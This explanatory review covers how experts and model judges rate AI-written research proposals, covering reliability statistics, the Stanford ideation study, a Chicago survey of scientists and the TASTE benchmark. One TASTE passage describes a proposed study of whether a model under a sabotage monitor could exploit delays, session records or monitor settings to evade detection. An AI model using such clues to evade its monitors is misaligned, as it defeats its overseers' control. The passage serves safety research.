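# Evaluating AI-Written Research Proposals: Expert Ratings of Feasibility and Grounding, and What Happens When the Proposals Are Carried Out

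## What is judged in a research proposal, and what counts as success

A research proposal is a written plan that sets out a problem, a hypothesis or method, and the experiments that would test it. Scientists write proposals to win grants or to decide what to do next, and other scientists have long scored them before anyone spends money on the work. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write proposals far faster than anyone can test them, so someone has to choose which ones to run. Researchers therefore study how experts rate AI-written proposals, what happens when someone carries them out, and how well the ratings predict the results.

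Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where an experiment often means running a program for hours or days. The findings may not carry over to sciences where a single test needs patients, animals or a season of fieldwork. Funding agencies have the longest record of rating proposals, and most of what researchers know about disagreement between raters comes from that record.

An expert rater is a researcher in the field who scores or compares proposals, and a model judge is a language model that does the same. A rubric is the written set of criteria and scale descriptions that raters follow. An executor is the person or automated agent who carries out someone else's proposal. "Idea" means a shorter version of a proposal.

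### Four questions about one proposal

An invented proposal might address the problem that language models sometimes answer questions about long documents with claims the documents do not support. The remedy is quote-first answering, in which the model must copy out the sentences it relies on before it answers. The hypothesis is that this step lowers the share of wrong answers by at least five percentage points. The plan is to put 2,000 questions from a public dataset to a freely available model, with and without the quoting step, and count the wrong answers. The budget is one graphics processor for three weeks.

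Feasibility is whether someone can carry out the proposal with the stated time, money, data, computing power and skill. The quote-first answering proposal is feasible. It would not be if it also required fifty lawyers to grade every answer, even though its hypothesis and citations would be the same. A law firm might still find that version feasible, because the problem is the mismatch between the plan and the budget. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out an idea written by a model or by a human expert. Six of the model-written ideas called for people to evaluate the outputs, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Another model-written idea included a comparison method that no budget could have made feasible, because it needs access to a network's inner workings and the commercial models it was meant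 for don't give outsiders that access.

Grounding is whether real prior work supports the proposal's claims, and whether the proposal describes its relation to that work correctly. Quote-first answering would be poorly grounded if its dataset did not exist. One executor in the study by Si and colleagues found that a dataset in the plan did not exist and removed it. Another idea relied on two real text collections for information about speakers' social background, which neither collection contains. A rater who checked only that the datasets exist would have missed this error. An executor can often fix a grounding error by substituting a suitable dataset, so poor grounding does not always make the experiment fail.

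Soundness, also called testability, is whether the planned experiment, if run, could test the hypothesis and support the intended conclusion. If the quoting step makes the model decline to answer more often, the number of wrong answers will fall, just as it would if the model declined every question. The result would then not support the intended conclusion, even though the experiment is easy to run and every citation is accurate. Counting correct answers as well would fix this.

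Novelty is how far the proposal differs from existing work. If two groups published quote-first answering last year and the proposal cites both, it is very well grounded but has little novelty, though it might still be worth running as a replication. Ideas can also be more novel but weaker in other respects. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) found that, on average, expert raters judged model-written ideas more novel than those of human experts but slightly less feasible. A single quality score would not have shown both differences.

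Rubrics differ in which qualities they score separately. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for generating proposals and scores their novelty separately from six other qualities, including soundness and "actionability", which is similar to feasibility. Its template also requires each proposal to state falsifiable predictions and the conditions that would refute them, so a rater can check whether the planned measurement could ever produce a refuting result.

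When a form also asks for an overall score, that score need not be an average of the others. In fiscal years 2010 to 2013, reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored applications on five criteria and on overall impact. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (Eblen, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) examined more than 123,700 applications from those years and found that the overall score mainly followed the score for Approach, the criterion covering the research plan, and to a lesser extent the score for Significance.

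### Scores, choices and rankings

Researchers collect judgments of proposals in three forms. The most familiar is a score on a scale. Si and colleagues gave reviewers of the finished projects a form with a novelty scale from 1 to 10 and written descriptions for six of the scores. A 1 means the work is essentially identical to many existing papers, a 5 means the differences are too small to justify a paper, and a 6 means the work is probably original enough for one. On the overall scale, the line between 5 and 6 is the acceptance threshold of a major AI conference. Reviewers also had to defend each score in two or three sentences.

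Scores show how large the difference between proposals is and allow comparison with proposals that other people rated, but some raters are stricter than others. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 reviews of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, scored from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 4.4 points above the overall mean in the humanities and 3.4 points below it in the social sciences. The scores alone don't show whether this gap reflects more lenient reviewers or better proposals.

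When raters choose between two proposals, it matters less that some raters are stricter than others, because the same rater sees both. But the choice doesn't show how good either proposal is. A rater who prefers quote-first answering to its rival may think neither is worth running. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 45 among ten proposals to 4,950 among a hundred.

In a ranking, a rater orders a whole set of proposals. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) asked AI agents to propose five small experiments from a recent paper and rank them from most to least worth pursuing. Ranking five proposals yields ten pairwise choices at once, but it doesn't show whether any of the five is good. Agencies sometimes turn scores into ranks. NIH reports a percentile for each application, which *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) defines as the percentage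 of applications reviewed by the same group that scored as well or better.

### What can come of a proposal

An execution outcome is what researchers observe after someone carries out the proposal. It has three levels, and "success" does not always refer to the same level in different studies.

The most basic measure of success is whether the experiment ran. Kanke counts an experiment as delivered when a rerun of its evaluation on a fresh machine finishes without error and writes a number. This is a low bar, because faulty code can also produce a number.

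At the next level of success, the result favours the hypothesis. Suppose a proposal predicts that quote-first answering will reduce wrong answers by five percentage points, but they fall only from 21.0% to 20.4%. That result does not favour the hypothesis. The verdict depends on the proposer's threshold, since a fall of four points would pass if the threshold were three and fail if it were five. Kanke had the agents fix a statistic and a threshold before anything ran. Si and colleagues instead asked reviewers to score effectiveness, meaning whether the method beat established alternatives.

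At the highest level, reviewers judged the value of the finished work. Si and colleagues used human experts' overall scores and found that scores for model-written ideas fell more between the proposal and the finished paper than scores for human ideas did. Kanke used three model judges to rate research value from 0 to 3.

A well-run experiment with a negative result succeeds at the lowest level, fails at the middle one, and may still deserve a high mark at the top one. Suppose the 95% confidence interval around the 0.6-point fall in wrong answers runs from a rise of 1.1 points to a fall of 2.3. The predicted fall of five points is well outside that interval, so other researchers can drop the method, and a company that was about to build it into a product can avoid the expense. The hypothesis was wrong, but the proposal's purpose was to test it, and there would have been little reason to run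 the test if raters could have known the answer beforehand.

With 60 questions, the same experiment might give an interval from a rise of nine points to a fall of ten, which would neither support nor weaken the hypothesis. The experiment would be unsound, and a rater could have seen that from the sample size. In Kanke's study, half of the experiments that the model judges considered sound but that missed their thresholds still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. Of the sound experiments that met their thresholds, a fifth gave inconclusive evidence. Language models also judged the evidence, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain, but judging experiments only by whether they met their thresholds would have misclassified many of them.

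Human reviewers do not always judge the levels separately. Si and colleagues report that reviewers' scores for finished projects often depended heavily on how well the method had performed. One reviewer justified a low overall score by noting that the method barely improved on a basic prompt. A study that uses these scores as its outcome measure will therefore count some proposals as poor even though they led to sound experiments with negative results.

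Running a proposal gives more direct evidence than rating it, as Liu and colleagues note, but the result depends on both the quality of the idea and the skill of whoever implements it. A careless programmer could make quote-first answering fail even if the idea is good. Si and colleagues let executors choose their topics and then assigned ideas within those topics at random, so that the ablest people could not pick the most promising ideas. Random assignment evens out skill between large groups of proposals, but any single proposal may still get an unusually strong or weak executor.

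### How noise hides a real link

Researchers usually measure how well ratings predict outcomes with a correlation, which is 0 when two measures have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together in a straight line. Noise in either measure shrinks the correlation, and ratings of proposals are very noisy.

Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how closely, two raters judging independently reach the same verdict. For choices between two proposals, the plain percentage of agreement is misleading because two raters tossing coins would agree half the time. The kappa statistic corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Agreement of 70% on a two-way choice gives a kappa of (70 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.4. For scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences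 between proposals rather than between raters of the same proposal. An intraclass correlation of 0.3 means that two raters' scores for the same proposals correlate at 0.3.

Real figures are about that low. Mutz and colleagues found 0.26 for single ratings at the Austrian fund, ranging from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) collected figures of 0.14 to 0.41 from several grant schemes. The figures for journals are little better. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies with an average intraclass correlation of 0.34 and an average kappa of 0.17.

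*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) attributes low agreement between raters mainly to the many aspects they have to judge, so it need not mean that they are incompetent. For example, one rater of a proposal on quote-first answering may care about its cost and another about its novelty. A tighter rubric would bring their ratings closer together, though a funder might prefer to hear both views.

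Psychologists worked out long ago what such noise does to a correlation. They call the steadiness of a measure its reliability, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise at all, and for a single rater's scores the intraclass correlation serves as the estimate. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, give the attenuation formula, which goes back to Charles Spearman:

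observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.6 and their true correlation is 0.5, a researcher should expect to observe a correlation of only 0.3. Hedge and colleagues calculate that the sample needed to detect the correlation then rises from 29 cases to 84.

Averaging several raters helps, because their independent errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

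reliability of the average of J raters = J × r / (1 + (J − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of a single rater. At the Austrian fund, where a proposal had 2.82 reviews on average, this step raised the reliability from 0.26 to about 0.50.

An invented example shows how the two formulas combine. Suppose the true correlation between proposal quality and outcome quality is 0.6, a strong link by the standards of such research. A single rater has a reliability of 0.3, and the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.5 because execution quality varies and reviewers disagree. With one rater per proposal, the expected correlation is 0.6 × √(0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.23. Four raters have a joint reliability of 1.2 / 1.9, or about 0.63, which raises the expected correlation to about 0.34. The last column below gives the approximate number of executed proposals a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting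 the link at the usual 5% significance level.

| Raters per proposal | Reliability of their average | Expected observed correlation | Executed proposals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 145 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 90 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 65 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 50 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.42 | 40 |

Even with unlimited raters, the observed figure would be 0.42 because the outcome would still be measured with noise. A study with a few dozen executed proposals and one or two raters for each could easily fail to detect the link, even though it is real and strong.

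Running the formula backwards to recover the true correlation from a weak observed one gives unstable results when the reliabilities are themselves rough estimates. In a small simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the "corrected" values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, though no correlation can exceed 1.

Noise in human ratings also limits how well a model judge can match them. A judge that perfectly measured the quality raters are trying to assess would correlate at only √0.3, about 0.55, with a single rater whose reliability is 0.3. Averaging ratings removes only the errors that raters make independently. If fluent prose misleads every rater, ten raters will agree closely but still be wrong. Reliability is necessary for a rating to predict anything, but it does not guarantee that the rating measures the right thing.

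### When only the top-rated proposals run

Funders and laboratories normally carry out only the proposals that raters liked best. This is sensible management, but it leaves no record of how the rejected proposals would have turned out, which is needed to check the raters. For example, if experts rate a hundred proposals and a laboratory carries out the top ten, six might turn out well. The ratings were worthless if about six in ten of the rejected proposals would also have turned out well, and excellent if only one in ten would have, but the laboratory's records would be the same either way.

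Reviewers' ratings are noisy, so some rejected proposals are probably good. Bartoš and Martinková consider NIH applications that each have about 2.8 reviewers, where the scores have a reliability of 0.34 and the top-scoring 18% are funded. They estimate that about 40% of the funded applications are not in the true top 18% and take the place of an equal number of better ones. They assume that noise is the only fault in the scores, so the real error rate is probably higher.

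Selection also weakens the correlation between ratings and outcomes among the proposals that do run, because they all have similar ratings. Lindner and Nakamura cite the psychologist Robert Thorndike, whose screening test for would-be pilots correlated at 0.64 with success in training. Among the top 13% of scorers, the correlation was only 0.18. Selection can lower measured agreement between raters in the same way. Several of the low agreement figures reviewed in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* came from studies that covered only a narrow band of applications, such as the top 18%, and an analysis of the full range found closer agreement.

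The best-known studies of grant review have outcomes only for applications that were funded. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) studied 102,740 funded grants with percentiles of 20 or better and found that the scores barely distinguished more productive grants from less productive ones. This is a problem for an agency that can fund only a third to a half of its good applications. But the result does not establish whether reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones, because the bad ones were never carried out. In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and later citations in another programme, but they could observe outcomes for only 227 of 2,063 applications.

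The few low-scoring grants that win funding are also not representative of the rest. At NIH, officials hand-pick them and negotiate changes before the work begins, so the project that runs differs from the one reviewers scored. According to Lindner and Nakamura, a fair test would fund projects at random across the whole range of scores, carry them out without improvements prompted by the review, and judge the results by something better than citation counts. Grant agencies have rarely been able to do this. Such a test is possible in machine learning, where an experiment can cost a few dollars, and Kanke had executors attempt every proposal regardless of its rank.

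## Blind expert ratings of model-written ideas

Comparing ratings with outcomes requires ratings that reflect the ideas themselves, not how well they were written up. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, Stanford University, 2024) introduced a way to collect such ratings, and most later studies adapt its protocol. Forty-nine researchers and a language model wrote ideas on the same topics, and 79 researchers rated them without knowing which were the model's. Two years later, a University of Chicago group instead asked thousands of scientists to rate variations on their own papers.

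### Making human and model ideas comparable

The Stanford team worried that reviewers might score an idea's topic, or something else about it, rather than the idea itself. If a model tends to produce ideas on safe topics and people tend to choose exciting ones, the people will look more creative than they are. The team therefore restricted everyone to prompting research, which tries to improve a language model's answers by changing its instructions and not the model itself. Such projects need little computing hardware, so other researchers could carry them out later. The seven prompting topics were social bias, computer code, safety, multilingual tasks, factual accuracy, mathematics and uncertainty. Each writer picked one, and the team matched every human idea with a model idea on the same topic. Each side had eleven ideas on factual accuracy, for example, and four on mathematics.

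The writers and the model worked from the same instructions, worked example and template. The template had seven parts: title, problem, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases, and a fallback plan in case the method failed. The test cases had to be concrete. For example, a proposal for quote-first answering would have to show a question that is answered incorrectly with the ordinary prompt and correctly with the quoting prompt, with both prompts written out.

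Style can also reveal whether a person or a model wrote a proposal. A language model therefore rewrote the proposals in one academic style and layout. It was instructed not to change the content, and Si checked every human proposal afterwards to make sure nothing was missing. In a small test, experts trying to distinguish human ideas from model ideas were right half the time, no better than chance. Length remained a possible clue, since model ideas averaged about 1,190 words and human ideas about 900. A longer plan can also seem more thorough.

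### How the model's ideas were chosen

The model was Anthropic's June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it searched a database of papers, kept the most relevant ones, and generated 4,000 short ideas, half of the time with ten of the papers' abstracts in its prompt. The team then removed near-duplicates, which left only about 200 ideas. The model expanded these into full proposals and rejected about 1% of them, either because a retrieved paper already contained the idea or because the plan contradicted itself or needed more labour or hardware than an academic laboratory has. The feasibility scores below therefore describe proposals that had already passed a lenient feasibility check.

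The model compared the remaining proposals two at a time to find the best ones. The team had first tested this method on 1,200 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, both rewritten as proposals, Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The new proposals went through a five-round tournament in which each win earned a point, and the top scorers became the first set of model ideas.

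Si picked a second set by hand from the same pool, to see how good the model's ideas would look with better selection. Just over a third of the ideas in this set were also in the set ranked by the model. Reviewers saw three sets of 49 ideas: human ideas, model ideas ranked by the model, and model ideas chosen by Si.

The human writers, most of them PhD students, had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best-rated ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. So the study compared a fairly ordinary idea from each person with the model's best few out of thousands. This comparison is reasonable for a laboratory that wants to know where its next idea could come from, but it does not show how the model's ideas compare with experts' best ideas.

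### The review form

Each idea had two to four reviewers, none from the writer's own institution. A review took 32 minutes on average. Reviewers promised not to use AI tools, and they gave each idea five scores from 1 to 10, with a written reason for each. The scores covered novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness (whether the method would beat existing ones), excitement (whether the finished project would influence the field), and the idea overall.

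When rating novelty, reviewers counted anything that appeared online before July 2024 as existing work. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to earlier papers to argue that an idea was not new. This suggests they took the task seriously, but an idea copied from a paper that none of its reviewers knew could still score well.

The feasibility question was how feasible the idea would be "for a typical CS PhD student to execute within 1-2 months". Reviewers were to assume plentiful paid access to commercial models but few graphics processors. The form described six of the ten scores:

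| Score | Meaning on the 2024 feasibility scale |
|---|---|
| 1 | The idea makes no sense, or its experiments are flawed and impossible to implement |
| 3 | The method or experiments have flaws, or need resources beyond any academic laboratory |
| 5 | Probably possible in the time, with careful planning and some changes to the proposal |
| 6 | Possible with reasonable planning |
| 8 | Straightforward to implement and run |
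| 10 | A few days' work without advanced skills |

The low end of this scale mixes feasibility with soundness. A cheap, clear plan can get a 3 because its experiment is flawed, and a flawless plan can get a 3 because it needs a thousand graphics processors. More funding could fix the second plan, but the first would need a redesign. Readers can tell which problem led to the score only from the reviewer's written reasons.

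### Scores for a 2024 model

Model ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, hand-picked model ideas 5.81, and human ideas 4.84. All three averages fall below 6, the score for an idea that is probably original enough for a paper. The gap between 5.64 and 4.84 is a little under half a standard deviation, so many human ideas still outscored many model ideas.

Reviews of the same idea, or by the same reviewer, are not independent, so the team analysed the scores three times, treating each review, then each idea, then each reviewer as one data point. The novelty gap was statistically significant in all three analyses. Model ideas also scored higher for excitement, 5.19 against 4.55, but that gap was not significant when each idea counted once. The overall scores, 4.85 and 4.68, did not differ significantly in any analysis.

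Human ideas scored higher on feasibility, averaging 6.61 against 6.34 for model ideas, but the difference was not significant in any analysis. The study's abstract describes the model ideas as slightly weaker on feasibility, which is true of the averages, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The result also doesn't show that the two groups were equally feasible. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from 0.77 points in favour of the human ideas to 0.23 points in favour of the model's. A 0.77-point gap would be about as large as the novelty gap. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.27 points would take around 800 reviews of each kind of idea, and this study had 119 of human ideas and 109 of model ideas.

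Reviewers' overall scores were also almost unrelated to their feasibility scores. The overall score correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but at only 0.10 with feasibility. A laboratory that ran the ideas with the highest overall scores would hardly be selecting for feasibility.

Reviewers often disagreed. The team randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half put those ideas on the same side. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gives 66.0% for the 2021 round of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 71.9% for ICLR submissions about language models in 2024. With the same correction for chance as kappa, the three figures are 0.12, 0.32 and 0.44.

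According to the team, this is because conference reviewers can see experimental results, while reviewers of ideas have to imagine them. The small number of reviews probably contributed too. Human ideas had 2.4 reviews each on average, so a "half" was often one reviewer.

Claude's pairwise ranking matched the reviewers' average scores on 53.3% of these top and bottom ideas, far below its 71.4% on conference submissions. The reviewers barely agreed with one another, so there was little consensus for the ranking to match. Still, the same ranker had chosen the first set of model ideas, and the hand-picked set averaged higher on all five qualities.

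These results cover one mid-2024 model working on one kind of computer science. The models of late 2026 are several generations newer, so the novelty lead and the small feasibility deficit may no longer be the same size. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out the ideas, the 2024 model's ideas fell behind the human ones on many measures.

### Why reviewers doubted the model's plans

The reviewers' written reasons give more detail than their average ratings. The team used Claude to group these comments, then checked the groups by hand. They did not count how often each complaint came up, so the comments show what kinds of fault reviewers found but not how common each was.

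Reviewers criticized some of the model's proposals as vague. One proposal included a step called "Constellation Formation", and a reviewer asked how to compute the weighted sum it called for. Another reviewer found an idea too general to judge. Other plans were clear but required too many resources. One called for further training of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, although the instructions assumed few graphics processors. Others needed native speakers or cultural experts to assess the outputs, or a dataset that didn't yet exist.

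Many complaints were about grounding or soundness. One plan used StereoSet as a question-and-answer dataset, but it contains only statements. Another was meant to show the value of considering several perspectives, but the reviewer noted that its test questions seemed to have a single correct interpretation. One proposal assumed that a model can mostly recognise its own false statements. Some plans lacked an obvious comparison, such as asking the model to recall a few relevant facts before it answers. Without that comparison, one could not conclude from a good result that the more elaborate method was worth the extra effort.

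Reviewers found the human ideas better grounded in existing work and more practical, but often less original. They wrote that the data for one idea already existed and little remained to specify, and that another idea would probably work but would not be groundbreaking.

### Scientists rate variations on their own papers

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger survey from James Evans's group at Chicago. The group collected 121,640 recent preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before journal review. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. The group excluded arXiv, the main preprint site for computer science, partly because language models have already seen so much of it in training. The survey therefore covers very little machine learning.

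For each paper, a language model wrote a short background and a "puzzle" without revealing the authors' hypothesis. In one example, the puzzle is why borrowers who are jointly responsible for a loan repay more reliably than similar people who borrow alone. The hidden hypothesis is that group members watch and pressure one another. A filter removed any puzzle with a sentence too close to the authors' hypothesis. Then 26 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek R1, proposed answers from the background and puzzle alone, and the paper's author received five clearly different answers.

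Of 112,101 scientists who received an invitation, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 complete sets of ratings. Participants first had to pass a short test. One question was whether it is more likely that exercise protects the heart or that two litres of soda a day improves memory. They then rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, "empirical feasibility" and the probability that it is true, and said how likely they would be to study it for a new paper.

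Only about 6% of those invited took part. Bao and colleagues found that respondents resembled non-respondents in citations, publications, career length and previous use of AI. But nobody could compare the two groups' opinions of AI, and opinions were strong, with some recipients of early invitations replying with hostile messages and others with praise.

"Feasibility" means something different here. A hypothesis gets a 9 if it states a clear relationship between measurable variables and the rater can readily picture an experiment to test it, and a 1 if nobody could measure the variables. Raters do not consider money, time or equipment, so a hypothesis that would take a twenty-year trial with 50,000 patients could still get a 9. This is closer to testability, but only part of it, because a hypothesis of one to three sentences contains no planned experiment to check. Feasibility scores from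 the two studies are therefore not comparable. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, sensibly recommends keeping novelty and feasibility separate, but this does not help if "feasibility" itself means two different things.

### What scientists would choose to study

Ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability were all lowest in social science. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worst where scholars hold competing interpretations, with no consensus to imitate. Stricter raters could also explain the gap, as with the Austrian grant scores.

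Medical researchers were the most willing to adopt the ideas, about 8% more willing than social scientists. Most of that gap comes from senior scientists. In every field, highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt an idea than less-cited colleagues who had rated it just as highly, but the difference was several times larger in social science than in other fields. Among junior scientists, willingness did not differ significantly between fields.

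Bao and colleagues examined which qualities made scientists want to pursue an idea. They compared the five ideas each scientist had rated, so that generous and strict raters would not distort the result. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point rise in willingness to study the idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Probability carried more weight in biology and medicine (about 0.33) than in social science (0.27). Bao and colleagues interpret this as caution, strongest in fields where a failed experiment costs the most.

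Scientists who avoid ideas with low probability scores may be avoiding nonsense rather than risk. The lowest score on the scale was for hypotheses that are "incoherent, logically flawed, and very likely to be false", and the highest was for ones that make sense.

In the Stanford study, by contrast, overall scores correlated more closely with novelty than with expected effectiveness, the nearest equivalent of probability. The fields and statistics differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. A plausible reason for it is that the Stanford reviewers were judging whether somebody else's idea could become a good conference paper, while the scientists in the survey were deciding how to spend their own time.

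The raters also preferred ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured how closely each model hypothesis resembled the rater's own hypotheses, using a standard measure of textual similarity on which identical texts score 1. When similarity was 0.1 higher, ratings were about 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.23 points higher for feasibility, but 0.32 points lower for novelty. Willingness to study the idea was also 0.13 points higher than those ratings would predict.

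Some of this is probably fondness for one's own ideas, but an author who has already tested a similar hypothesis also has evidence about whether it is true. A higher probability rating may simply reflect that evidence, and the survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Model judges and a model trained on the ratings

Bao and colleagues gave three language models the same rating instructions as the scientists. None of the models' ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. The models tended to score everything slightly above the middle of the scale, and telling them to use the extremes barely widened the range of their scores.

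A correlation of 0.35 is low, but noise in the scientists' ratings lowers it. If those ratings had a reliability of 0.3, about the same as a single grant reviewer's, the true correlation would be about 0.64. The actual reliability is unknown because almost every idea had only one rater.

The group then used the ratings to train a judge of their own. They started with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and had it assign a score to each hypothesis. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a prediction of which hypothesis the author would rate higher:

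chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If both items in a pair have equal scores, the predicted chance that the author prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73% for the higher-scoring item. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the authors' preferences, and it requires a wider lead when an author's two ratings were far apart. The trained scorer is called a reward model. The table gives the percentage of new pairs on which each judge agreed with the author.

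| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea separately | 43 | 41 | 55 |
| o4-mini Deep Research, forced to choose between two | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| Skywork, an existing general-purpose reward model | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| Reward model trained on biologists' ratings, tested in biology | 69 | 62 | 67 |
| Reward model trained on social scientists' ratings, tested in social science | 64 | 62 | 67 |

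Some figures in the first row are below 50 because a judge that gives both ideas the same score gets no credit. When o4-mini, a model from OpenAI, had to pick one idea, it did much better, and the trained models' lead over it shrank to between three and eight percentage points. Bao and colleagues put little trust in the forced choices, because the models often changed their answers when the two ideas swapped places or when they were asked which idea was worse. In biology, the new judge improves least over forced choice on feasibility, the quality that matters most to someone planning an experiment.

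The group's human benchmark was 61%, which is how often a second reviewer agrees with the first about which of two conference submissions is better. The trained models beat that figure, but the comparison is rough. The 61% comes from reviews of finished papers at 46 conferences, many of them in computer science. The trained models were also given the author's own hypotheses, a clue to personal taste that a second reviewer would lack. Authors rate ideas like their own as more probable and less novel, so the models may succeed partly by detecting that resemblance.

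### What is gained and lost when authors do the rating

Scientists know the subjects of their own papers better than almost any reviewer does. The Stanford reviewers chose their topics, but rated their familiarity with them at only 3.7 out of 5 on average. An author may also know why an obvious experiment fails, or that a rival laboratory has already tried it. Whether to pursue an idea is also a practical decision for an author, who could start work on it the next week. Bao and colleagues could recruit thousands of scientists, in fields that no panel of 79 could cover, because the task follows from work the raters have already done.

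Gu and Krenn (2026), in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, also tailored ideas to their raters. Their system, SciMuse, combined each rater's recent work with a colleague's. More than 100 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting they found the ideas, and the average was 2.40 out of 5. Gu and Krenn did not measure feasibility, and they point out that an interesting idea can still be impractical.

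Authors' ratings mix the quality of an idea with how closely it matches what they already believe. An author may give an unfamiliar approach a low probability score because it is wrong or because the author has spent ten years on a different one. The Stanford design reduces this problem by giving each idea to several people with no stake in it.

The survey was not blind either, because participants read at the start that AI had produced the hypotheses. A scientist who dislikes AI could mark them all down. The survey also included no human-written hypotheses, so it can show which model ideas scientists prefer but not whether the models do better or worse than people.

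A survey could recover much of the missing information if it sent each idea to its source paper's author and two outside experts, and mixed in some human-written ideas without labeling which were which. The outsiders' ratings would show how much the author's verdict depends on personal attachment, and how often independent experts agree on an idea. The 25,139 sets of ratings cannot show that agreement because most come from single raters.

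## How far experts agree: the TASTE study of AI safety proposals

The Stanford reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to make expert judgments of proposals more consistent. Ten researchers individually scored 135 model-written proposals, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The team then filtered the revised scores to build a benchmark, a fixed test of whether a model judge can pick which of two proposals an expert preferred.

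The proposals concern AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Much of this research is about systems that nobody has built yet, so often no experiment could settle which proposal is better, and people rely on expert judgment. The ten raters came from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, a research centre, and had between six months and four years of experience in the field.

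### How 45 questions became 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for the four-month Anthropic Fellows Program. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and inferred a question that could have motivated it. One question was what research would help when a defence against malicious instructions scores well on benchmarks but fails against new attacks in real use. The team removed questions that were vague or gave away the original idea, added some of their own, and ended up with 45.

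For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals in batches of four, and a model judge kept the best of each batch. A model then scored the remaining 20 by how closely they resembled any of the 93 human proposals, because the team had found this resemblance to be a useful sign of quality. An AI agent picked three, aiming for quality and variety. Finally, the model expanded each proposal and compressed it to between 200 and 250 words, repeating this ten times, and a model judge chose the best version.

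The team acknowledges that selecting for resemblance to human work made the proposals less novel. The filtering probably also narrowed the range of quality that raters saw, which tends to lower agreement. And because model judges had already removed the proposals they considered weak, the remaining differences may be ones that models detect poorly, which would make the benchmark harder for models than an unfiltered pool.

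One of the proposals concerns safeguards that monitor an AI system for sabotage. Researchers usually test these by giving an attacking model a description of the safeguards. But a model inside such a system might also observe delays and other traces of the monitor, and the project would test whether those clues help it escape detection. It compares a model that has only the description with one that also has records of its earlier sessions and one that has the monitor's exact settings. If even the exact settings don't help, the clues can't matter in this setup. Raters can judge from the text whether a plan like this is sound, which was not possible with the short hypotheses in the Chicago survey.

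### A scale anchored to kinds of author

Raters gave each proposal three scores from 1 to 5. The high-level score covered the problem, the research questions and the promised result, and the approach score covered the plan. The overall score, which the team used for the benchmark, was to be roughly the average of the two, but raters could lean towards whichever part mattered more in that area of research. The written scale compares a proposal with the work of different kinds of author:

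| Overall score | Comparable to |
|---|---|
| 5 | An idea from a mentor in the program, an experienced full-time researcher |
| 4 | A research fellow's idea on a good day |
| 3 | A research fellow's ordinary idea, such as one pitched over lunch |
| 2 | An idea that is surprisingly good for a language model but weak for a person |
| 1 | A typical language model's idea |

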